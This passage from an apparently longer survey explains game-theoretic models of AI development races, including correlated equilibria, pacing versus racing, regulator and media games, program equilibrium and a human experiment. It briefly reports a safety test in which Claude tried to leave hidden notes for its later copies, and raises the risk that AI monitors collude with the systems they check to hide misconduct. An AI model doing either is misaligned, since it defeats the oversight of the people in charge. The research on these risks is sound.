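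Obeying the mediator is optimal under either recommendation. A developer told to choose Unsafe can infer that its rival was told to choose Safe, so it gets 3.5 by obeying and 3 by switching. A developer told to choose Safe knows only that its rival is equally likely to have received either recommendation. It gets 1.5 on average whether it obeys or switches, so it is indifferent. To make obeying strictly better in this case too, the mediator could draw the both-Safe outcome 30% of the time and each of the other two outcomes 35% of the time, which lowers the average payoff only to about 2.13.

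The recommendations have to be private. If the mediator announced every draw publicly, a developer that heard "both Safe" would switch to Unsafe and get 3.5. With public announcements, the mediator can only alternate between the two outcomes in which exactly one developer plays Unsafe, and each developer averages 1.75.

If the game is repeated, the developers can sustain full restraint by choosing Safe in every round and falling back on the mixed equilibrium after a breach, provided δ is at least (3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 1.5), or one quarter.

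| Equilibrium of the fined example | Average payoffs | Both Unsafe | At least one Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one developer is Unsafe | 3.5 and 0 | Never | Always |
| Mixed | 1.5 each | 25% | 75% |
| Correlated, equal draws | 2.17 each | Never | 67% |
| Repeated, δ at least 1/4 | 3 each | Never | Never |

If an accident requires two Unsafe developers, the mediator prevents all of them. If one Unsafe developer is enough, the mediator hardly helps.

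A mediator who only makes recommendations also wouldn't help in the original example, because Unsafe is dominant there and each developer would ignore advice to be Safe. A mediator could help if players can hand their decisions to it and everyone knows its plan, an arrangement that Tewolde and colleagues also tested. In the two-developer example, the mediator would choose Safe for both developers if both delegate, and Unsafe for a developer that delegates alone. A developer that refuses then gets at most 1 instead of 3. Across the four games, this arrangement raised the language models' average from 0.07 to 0.70.

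### A race that changes as it goes

Players in a repeated game face the same choices and payoffs each round, but in a real AI race, a developer that speeds up today has a stronger model tomorrow. Modellers describe such situations with a state, which summarises everything about the past that affects future payoffs. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, players' choices depend only on the current state.

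This restriction rules out the grim trigger in the repeated two-developer example, because nothing carries over between rounds and so there is only one state. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is Unsafe in every round, however patient the developers are. Markov perfect equilibrium gives a more specific forecast than subgame-perfect equilibrium, but partly because it excludes threats that real developers might make.

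*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model by Fudenberg and Koh from September 2026, shows what happens when the state does change. This is the race, introduced earlier, in which outrunning safety research risks a disaster that ends both developers' profits for good. In detail, it has four parts:

- Capability: this is the total of a developer's past speeds, which range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed).
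- Safety threshold: safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. What matters is how far the leading developer's capability is above this threshold.
- Hazard: this is the rate at which disaster strikes once the leader is above the threshold. It stays the same or rises with the distance, and pausing doesn't remove it until safety research has caught up.
- Payoffs: a developer's profit grows at rate α (alpha) as its own capability rises and shrinks at the smaller rate β (beta) as its rival's rises. It discounts future profits at rate *r*.

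In the model, development itself costs nothing, and the developers ignore any harm that a disaster does to other people. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if the developers cared about that harm.

They compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a developer goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, a developer that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader chooses how far above the threshold to go, if at all, and then waits for safety research and its rival to catch up. When the two are level, they race if they are below the threshold, move at speed *g* if they are on it, pause if they are a little above it, and race if they are far above it.

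### When pacing together pays more

Suppose both developers are level and exactly on the safety threshold, and that each is earning a profit of 1 per year. If they pace together, both capabilities grow at speed *g*, so profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) and there is no risk. A profit that starts at 1, grows at a steady rate and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1 divided by *r* minus the growth rate. Pacing together is therefore worth

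1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If they race together, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the developers are now above the threshold. A constant hazard λ (lambda) works like extra discounting, because each future profit arrives only if no disaster has happened yet. Racing together is worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Comparing the two denominators shows that pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing. If the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one does.

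With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the condition requires an effective hazard of at least 0.1, which is about a 9.5% chance of disaster per year if the rates are yearly. Below that hazard, two developers that care only about profit would rather race together than pace together. With *r* = 0.3, pacing is worth 5, while racing is worth 6.7 at a hazard of 0.05 and 4 at a hazard of 0.15. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured α, β or the hazard.

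### When pacing or racing is stable

The calculation so far shows which joint path the developers prefer. A path is an equilibrium only if no developer would gain by departing from it alone, which the calculation doesn't test.

To find the equilibria, α and β are needed separately. The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

| Effective hazard | With these numbers | Joint path both prefer | Racing is Markov perfect | Pacing is Markov perfect |
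|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Racing | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Pacing | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.25 | Pacing | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition for pacing to be worth more than racing together. A developer that leaves the pacing path and races alone faces the same hazard as if both were racing, because the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. Its payoff is at least as high, because its rival is no further ahead than in a joint race. So each developer can guarantee itself at least the value of racing together, and it will leave the pacing path if that value exceeds the value of pacing.

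The upper cutoff comes from a developer facing a rival that will race whatever happens. Holding back to speed *g* for a while avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard is greater than that loss. The rate β does not affect this cutoff because the rival's capability grows either way.

Between the cutoffs, both developers prefer pacing, but both may race because each expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival races gets 0.3448 from racing and only slightly less, 0.3396, from holding back until the rival catches up. This region resembles a Stag Hunt more than a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the answer to the old dispute over which game describes the AI race may depend mainly on the size of the hazard.

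Even when pacing is an equilibrium, developers have to start early. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.15, level developers already past the threshold pause only if safety research can catch up within about a year. If it needs longer, they race, because pausing would mean giving up too much growth while the risk continues.

### What history adds

Allowing strategies to depend on history, as subgame-perfect equilibrium does, changes less here than in the repeated two-developer example. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent joint pacing from the threshold is a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when its payoff is at least as high as that of racing together. A grim trigger sustains it, with both developers pacing until either departs and then both racing forever. The condition is the same as for Markov perfect equilibrium because a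 developer that breaks away gains a lead, and the lead is part of the state.

Letting strategies depend on history does allow some outcomes that the pacing strategy doesn't reach. With a constant hazard between the cutoffs, and if *r* plus the hazard is less than α (here, 0.3 + 0.15 < 0.5), some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives both developers a higher payoff than pacing does. In that equilibrium, they take turns developing at risk, each trusting the other to reciprocate, so cooperation between developers can increase the danger to everyone else.

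At low risk, both developers always race from a tie on the threshold in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. But this result requires *r* plus the effective hazard to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 1.7 with these numbers. A profit a year away would have to count for only about a fifth of a profit today. For more patient developers, the model leaves open whether history-dependent strategies could sustain something other than a permanent race, although permanent pacing is still impossible. Fudenberg and Koh also derive a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. The ceiling applies when *r* is greater than α and *g* is above one half, and it relies on a developer that pauses being partly protected by its rival's own wish to avoid a disaster.

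### Hidden capabilities

All this assumes that each developer sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, adds no risk and is invisible to the rival. A developer can therefore race in secret during the lag and build a lead that its rival can never close.

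Pacing remains impossible below the lower cutoff and is possible with any lag at or above the upper one. Between them, if the hazard has a ceiling below the upper cutoff, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used here and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about four months at a hazard of 0.11, 1.8 years at 0.15 and 4.6 years at 0.2. Hidden progress is therefore most likely to prevent pacing when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing possible. These results use plain Nash equilibrium, a weaker standard than the one in the table, under which racing together is an equilibrium with any lag. They suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal work.

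Earlier in the year, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modelled two developers that cannot restart once they stop. The risk comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both have stopped. The paper begins with remarks by two company heads in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

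If two developers can each see immediately when the other stops, they don't race forever, provided the hazard eventually outweighs the gains from going further. A developer that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long enough delay, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Trust also matters, because a rival might be a type that never stops. In a version of the model where the hazard is high enough from the start for both developers to want a joint stop, the only outcome under low trust is a race to disaster. Under intermediate trust, stopping at once is also an equilibrium. Faster detection can then backfire, because each developer loses little by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops first. Detection has to become faster still before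 stopping at once is an equilibrium again. A moderately fast inspection scheme could therefore do harm in this model, although instant observation gives the best results.

### What may be different for AI players

These theories assume that players remember the past, keep the same goals and can't see how other players make decisions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that autonomous AI systems might break all three assumptions by choosing what to remember, changing their own goals during a game and basing their choices on each other's source code. As an example of choosing what to remember, they cite a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

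Game theorists have studied in detail games played by programs that can read each other's source code. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. In the two-developer example, two CliqueBots would both choose Safe and get 3 each. A player that submitted anything else would face Unsafe and get at most 1. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, without the threat of future punishment.

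CliqueBot is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's code makes it choose Unsafe. FairBot, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes, instead searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. No other program can exploit it, since it never cooperates without a proof.

When two FairBots meet, the reasoning seems circular, because each needs proof that the other will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to explain why they do cooperate. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that the FairBots cooperate. The system can prove from their code alone that a proof of cooperation would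 make them cooperate, so it can also prove that they cooperate. Both programs find this proof and cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues note that this also works for a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length, if that length is large enough.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium here too. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of this kind, analysing other programs' code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are much harder to analyse than tournament programs, because their behaviour comes from hundreds of billions of learned numbers.

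Players might still learn something about each other, such as that they are copies of the same model. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this kind of partial knowledge in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. They regard this as a danger, because if one AI system is assigned to check another, the two may cooperate by hiding misconduct from the people in charge.

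*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, AI agents in an endlessly repeated game eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, without special training. In Kang's model, each agent keeps a list of strategies that its opponent might be following and updates their probabilities after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plays the best response to it for the rest of the game. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because the models' answers are partly random.

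The proof needs several assumptions:

- The game must not belong to a class in which learning and good play conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors. Both the original and the fined two-developer examples pass this test.
- No agent may rule out in advance something that can actually happen.
- Each agent's list must be finite and include the opponent's true strategy.
- The opponent's moves must eventually reveal that strategy, or at least narrow the list to strategies that are equivalent from then on.

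The last two assumptions are demanding when the opponent is an unfamiliar system that is also learning. Kang tested the theory with copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games, and the results matched the predictions. But Kang supplied the lists of strategies and chose ones that could be told apart by their moves, so the experiments don't show that the assumptions hold outside the laboratory. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agents take to converge.

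The outcome also depends on how far ahead the agents reason. Kang shows that agents that predict only the opponent's next move, and respond to that, settle on an equilibrium of the single round, which in the two-developer example means both choose Unsafe. Agents that plan for the whole game can sustain restraint, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. The "failures" in Kang's title are failures to reach an equilibrium, so two developers that both choose Unsafe in every round don't count as a failure.

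## Adding more developers, users and regulators

The games so far have had two developers and at most one regulator. Adding developers raises the risk even if each one behaves as before. If every Unsafe developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is 19% with two Unsafe developers (1 − 0.9²) and 41% with five (1 − 0.9⁵).

This calculation is wrong if the developers' accidents are linked. Five developers that build on the same flawed technique might all have an accident or all avoid one, and the total risk would still be 10%. It would also be 10% if only the winner of a race could cause a disaster. In that case, the number of developers would matter only if it changed how careful they were.

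### A payoff rule for any number of developers

With more than two developers, each one's payoff depends on how many of the others are Safe. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, give a rule for this. In each round, the developers share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. A Safe developer has a speed of 1 and pays a cost *c* for precautions. An Unsafe developer has a higher speed, *s*, and pays nothing. If *k* of the *N* developers are Safe, the speeds add up to *D* = *k* + *s*(*N* − *k*). Leaving out any chance of getting caught, the payoffs for the round are:

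- Safe: *b*/*D* − *c*
- Unsafe: *s* × *b*/*D*

The table uses *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, the values from the experiments with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

| | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| All Safe | 1 each | −0.2 each |
| One Unsafe, the rest Safe | Unsafe 2.4, Safe 0.6 | Unsafe 1.09, Safe −0.27 |
| One Safe, the rest Unsafe | Unsafe 2.4, Safe 0.6 | Unsafe 0.86, Safe −0.43 |
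| All Unsafe | 2 each | 0.8 each |

Unsafe is dominant in both columns, and the gain from switching to it is similar, at 1.4 with two developers and between 1.2 and 1.3 with five. But adding developers makes it harder for Safe ones to make a profit, because five developers split the same market that two did and each still pays the full cost of precautions. If all are Safe, they make a profit only if *b* is greater than *Nc*, which here means fewer than four developers. This assumes a fixed market size. If the market grew to 10 when there were five developers, all of them could be Safe and still earn 1 each.

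In a single round, developers get a higher payoff when all choose Unsafe than when all choose Safe, however many developers there are, so the game is again Deadlock. Any reason for restraint must therefore come from the risk of an accident.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of how the number of developers affects their caution. It makes these assumptions:

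- Each developer has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ (mu). It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
- A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A large μ therefore means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster. Losers cannot cause one.
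- A developer gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, for enmity, runs from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

In the simplest case, nobody knows any developer's capability, even their own. A developer that lowers its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. But lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the developer would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*N*. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of μ/(*eN*), or at 1 if 1 is smaller. With more developers, each is less likely to win, so lowering its own safety level adds less to the risk of disaster.

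Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where developers know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each developer knows | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra developers raise the risk in every row, but not in every case. When skill matters a great deal and developers know only their own capability, only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two developers to 1.3% with five.

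More surprisingly, information raises the risk. A developer that knows nothing has to plan for an average race, in which a small cut in safety rarely changes the winner. If it knows that a rival is close behind, it has a strong reason to cut corners. If it knows that it is far ahead, it can be careful, but in the table this doesn't offset the added risk in close races. But information can also lower the risk. With two developers, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both know everything.

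The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the same model, for a race between two states, so the better performer is more likely, but not certain, to win. In this version, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless small leads come close to deciding the race. If the loser also contributes to the risk, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows.

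In the more recent dynamic model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because developers use information differently in each model. In Armstrong's model, developers choose once, so they can learn only how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can watch each other and respond, so openness lets each one check that the other is holding back.

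### How evolutionary models work

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that developers calculate their best choice exactly, whereas evolutionary models assume only that they notice who is doing well and copy them. In an evolutionary model, a population of, say, 100 developers play against each other at random. At each step, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The probability of switching is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the other's average payoff minus its own and β (beta) is the selection strength.

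If half of the population is Safe in the two-developer example, Safe developers average a payoff of 1.5 and Unsafe ones 3. A Safe developer that compares itself with an Unsafe one switches to Unsafe 50% of the time if the selection strength, β, is 0, 54% if it is 0.1 and 82% if it is 1. When β is low, developers often fail to copy a better strategy and sometimes copy a worse one.

Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. If this is rare enough, the population is nearly always all Safe or all Unsafe, and the modeller only has to calculate how often one developer's switch spreads to all the others. With 100 developers and β = 0.1, a switch to Unsafe spreads through a Safe population about 18% of the time, while a switch to Safe spreads through an Unsafe population less than once in ten million attempts. The population is therefore Unsafe almost all of the time in the long run,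 and the model's forecast is the share of time spent in each state.

Here the forecast is the same as the Nash equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, an evolutionary model can help choose between them. With an expected fine of 1.5, Safe does better when fewer than half of the developers are Safe, and Unsafe does better when more than half are. A large population of imitators therefore settles at about half Safe and half Unsafe, which matches the mixed equilibrium rather than either of the two equilibria in which exactly one developer is Unsafe.

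Han and colleagues use this method for a race with a prize at the end. Unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast, but each one risks a setback that costs it everything it has earned. There are three strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and a conditional strategy that starts Safe and stays Safe only as long as everyone else does. In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. With *s* = 1.5, there are then three ranges of risk:

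| | Setback risk with two developers | Setback risk with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers earn more if all are Unsafe, and Unsafe spreads | Below 33% | Below 33% |
| Developers earn more if all are Safe, but Unsafe spreads | 33% to 78% | 33% to 94% |
| Developers earn more if all are Safe, and Safe spreads | Above 78% | Above 94% |

The 33% threshold doesn't depend on the number of developers. They share one prize whether all are Safe or all are Unsafe, but Unsafe developers get it 1.5 times as fast. Developers therefore earn more when all are Unsafe, as long as the chance of losing their winnings is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%.

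The 78% figure comes from comparing the two strategies when a developer is equally likely to face a Safe or an Unsafe rival. A Safe developer gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, which is three times as much on average, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. The Unsafe strategy therefore spreads unless the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. With five developers, the threshold is higher because a single Unsafe developer can take the prize from the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

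Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should step in only in the middle range of risk, and that below a 33% risk they would do harm by slowing innovation. But their conclusion counts only what the developers earn. A setback in the model hurts the Unsafe developer and, in an extended version, its rivals. If accidents also hurt the public, regulation could be justified at a much lower risk.

In long races, income from each round matters more than the prize. With the values used earlier, five Safe developers lose 0.2 per round. If all five were Unsafe, even a certain setback would leave them with 0, which is better than a loss. So no amount of risk to themselves would make all five prefer that everyone be Safe.

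### Users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three populations, each of which imitates only its own members. Users decide whether to trust an AI system and use it. Developers choose Safe or Unsafe. Regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. With numbers from one of their simulations, the payoffs when users trust are:

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
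|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

ε (epsilon) is the fraction of the normal benefit that users get from an unsafe system, and it is negative if the system does them more harm than good. Regulators earn 4 when people use AI, for example through a tax on sales. If users don't trust AI, nobody earns anything, but Safe developers and enforcing regulators still pay their costs of 0.5.

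In this basic version, regulators always do better by not enforcing, so enforcement dies out. Developers then switch to Unsafe because their payoff is 4 instead of 3.5. A larger penalty would not help, since nobody would impose it. If ε is positive, users keep using AI anyway, so their trust is no evidence that it is safe. With ε = 0.2, for example, they get 0.8 from an unsafe system instead of 4, which is still more than they would get by not using AI. If ε is negative, they stop using it.

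One remedy is to reward regulators for each Unsafe developer they catch. If every developer is Unsafe, regulators gain by enforcing once the reward exceeds 1, the combined cost of enforcing and punishing. But once developers respond by becoming Safe, regulators have nobody left to catch, which leads to the same cycle as in the inspection game. If ε is negative, this remedy can fail altogether, because once nobody uses AI, there are no rewards to earn and no population has a reason to change.

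The other remedy is for users to trust only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. A regulator that doesn't enforce then loses its income from AI use. The payoffs imply that trust, Safe development and enforcement can last together under two conditions:

- Enforcement costs the regulator less than it earns when people use AI (here, 0.5 against 4).
- The penalty for an Unsafe developer is larger than the cost of being Safe (here, 1.5 against 0.5).

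This state also needs enough participants to start. Safe development spreads only while the share of users who trust, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce, is above 0.5/1.5, or one third.

If enforcement costs 5, the first condition fails and regulators stop enforcing the rules. Conditional trust can then leave users worse off when ε is positive, because they refuse systems that would have helped them somewhat. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for the most advanced models, since regulators have to compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff.

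Users also need to know which regulators are doing their job, and in this model they find out without any effort. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who can check on developers themselves, and defines trust as checking less often. If users trust completely and stop checking, developers can shift more and more risk onto them. Making checking easier helps users decide how much trust is justified.

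### Adding the media

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who tell users whether to adopt a system. A commentator can pay to investigate, which guarantees a correct recommendation. A commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong with a fixed probability. Correct recommendations improve a commentator's reputation and wrong ones damage it. Users either follow the recommendations or never adopt AI.

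Investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of being wrong without it, multiplied by the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong. Suppose a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time, gains 1 from a correct recommendation and loses 1 from a wrong one. Investigating is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it is worthwhile at a cost of 0.5 but not at a cost of 5.

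The outcome depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they investigate developers, users adopt only Safe systems, so an Unsafe developer earns nothing while a Safe one earns 3.5. Trust and Safe development can last without enforcement, and regulators stop enforcing. If commentators investigate regulators instead, the two conditions from the three-party game also apply, so enforcement must be affordable and penalties must be large enough.

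This result relies on the questionable assumption that commentators who don't investigate are wrong just as often when every developer is Safe as when many are Unsafe. But if every developer were Safe, a commentator could recommend everything without checking and always be right. Commentators would then have no reason to investigate, and developers could go back to being Unsafe. Balabanova and colleagues also point out that the media may have agendas of their own, but the commentators in their model choose only whether to investigate.

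Language models also played the game. In each game, a single model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played all four roles for one round without communication. The prompt described the roles, listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices and called the actions "Option A" and "Option B". Several results matched the theory. Commentators investigated when a good reputation was worth enough, users adopted AI because even unsafe systems gave them a small benefit, and regulators did not enforce when commentators were investigating developers.

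When commentators investigated regulators, however, the regulators still mostly failed to enforce, and developers were less safe than the theory predicted. The sample prompt sets the cost of enforcement at 5, more than the 4 a regulator earns when people use AI. If these runs used the same cost, refusing to enforce was the right choice, which may explain what the regulators did. A single round can't show whether good behavior would spread by imitation, which is the main question in an evolutionary model.

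### Two jurisdictions and developers that can move

Alalawi and colleagues leave competition between regulators in different parts of the world for future work. They suggest a model in which developers move to places with more favourable rules and regulators copy the blocs that are doing best. The two-developer example gives an idea of when this would lead to lax rules.

Suppose both developers are in a strict jurisdiction where the expected fine is above 2, high enough to make them choose Safe. A neighbouring jurisdiction has no fine, and moving there costs *m*. A developer that moves and chooses Unsafe gets 5 − *m* if its rival is Safe and 1 − *m* if its rival is Unsafe. These are the same payoffs as under a fine of *m*, so the strict jurisdiction's fine deters Unsafe no more than a fine of *m* would. If moving costs more than 2, both developers stay and choose Safe. If it costs less than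 1, both move.

Now suppose developers can move at almost no cost and the jurisdictions choose their rules first. Hosting a developer is worth 2 to a jurisdiction. Each jurisdiction hosts one developer if their rules are the same, but if only one jurisdiction is lax, it attracts both. Two Unsafe developers harm both jurisdictions equally, wherever the developers are based.

| Harm to each jurisdiction | Both strict | Only one lax | Both lax | Equilibria |
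|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 each | Lax 3, strict −1 | 1 each | Both lax |
| 3 | 2 each | Lax 1, strict −3 | −1 each | Both strict, or both lax |

If the harm is below 2, the regulators face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and competition is certain to produce lax rules. Above 2, they face a Stag Hunt, and strict rules can last if each jurisdiction expects the other to keep them. But a strict jurisdiction next to a lax one always does better by becoming lax too, because otherwise it suffers the harm without hosting any developers.

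Strict rules are less stable when regulators imitate each other. In the second row, a jurisdiction that becomes lax on its own lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, so a regulator that thinks ahead would not do it. If one does it anyway, it still looks more successful than its strict neighbour, which gets −3. If the neighbour copies whoever is doing better, it would become lax too, and both would end up with −1.

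Two changes to the set-up favour strict rules. If harm falls only on the host jurisdiction, being strict is always better once each Unsafe developer causes more than 2 units of harm. If a jurisdiction applies its rules to every AI system sold there, as the European Union does under its AI Act, moving doesn't help a developer unless it is willing to give up that market.

### What larger models lose

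Each new kind of player adds numbers that the modeller has to choose. The two-developer example has only four payoffs. The basic game of users, developers and regulators has eight parameters, and the version with the media has 13. Trying every combination of three values per parameter would take 6,561 runs for the basic game and about 1.6 million for the version with the media. Without a simple rule like the one from Han and colleagues, even a game with only developers can need many numbers. Five developers with two actions each have 32 possible outcomes, which means 160 separate payoffs.

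Larger games are also harder to solve. For states in which every member of each population does the same thing, Balabanova and colleagues could work out the conditions for stability on paper. They had formulas for the possible equilibria when all four populations are mixed, but couldn't tell in general when these formulas were valid, so they used a computer to check 10,000 random sets of parameters.

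Mistakes also become harder to notice. In one case, Alalawi and colleagues list a state with Safe developers and no enforcement as stable, but a developer there would save the cost of precautions by switching to Unsafe, according to their own payoffs.

More realistic models would be worth this trouble if researchers could measure the parameters, but there is little data on what enforcement costs a regulator or how much users lose from an unsafe system. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list the interaction of companies, users and regulators as an open research problem. Alalawi and colleagues call for tests against real behavior. Until then, they recommend using their model to work out what policymakers have to assume when they expect a set of rules to succeed.

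## One race game played by people and by language models

Researchers can test a race model by having people play it for money. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). A month later, Pham and colleagues gave the same game to language models. The two studies aren't independent, since Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote the second.

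### The rules and the players

Each participant played a company racing a stranger's company for "technological supremacy". The written instructions didn't mention AI. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each round also earned them points, with the same payoffs as in the two-developer market described earlier. Each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

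From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player with more steps won a prize of 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were tied.

The winner, or both players after a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% risk. A player who lost the race faced no risk of a setback and kept the points from its rounds.

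Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. The prize of 100 points was worth £2. Of the 471, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test of the rules five times. The main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 people in 172 pairs made after the first round.

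### When racing together stops paying

If both players choose Safe in all nine rounds, they tie, and each gets 50 + 9 = 59. If both always choose Unsafe, each gets 50 + 18 = 68 but keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the maximum risk. Each player's expected payoff is then 68(1 − *p*), which is less than 59 when *p* is above about 13%.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
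|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61.2 each | Unsafe 109.4, Safe 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27.2 each | Unsafe 48.6, Safe 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 each | 6.8 each | Unsafe 12.2, Safe 5.4 |

Two players who race do slightly better than two who don't in the 10% group, but much worse in the 60% and 90% groups. If players had to pick one action for the whole race, though, none of the three groups would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which requires a maximum risk between 13% and 51%. At 60% and 90% the game would be a Stag Hunt, because racing against a Safe rival earns less than 59.

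But players can change course during the race, which makes Unsafe tempting again. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that player takes a 10% risk and gets about 99 points on average instead of 59.

The rules also reward losing on purpose. If the maximum is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same gets 6.8 on average. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on gets 16.6, because staying half a step behind removes the risk of a setback. In a real AI race, being slightly behind probably would not protect a developer from accidents.

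### The planned tests found no effect

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people with a 90% maximum to choose Unsafe less often than people with a 60% maximum. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

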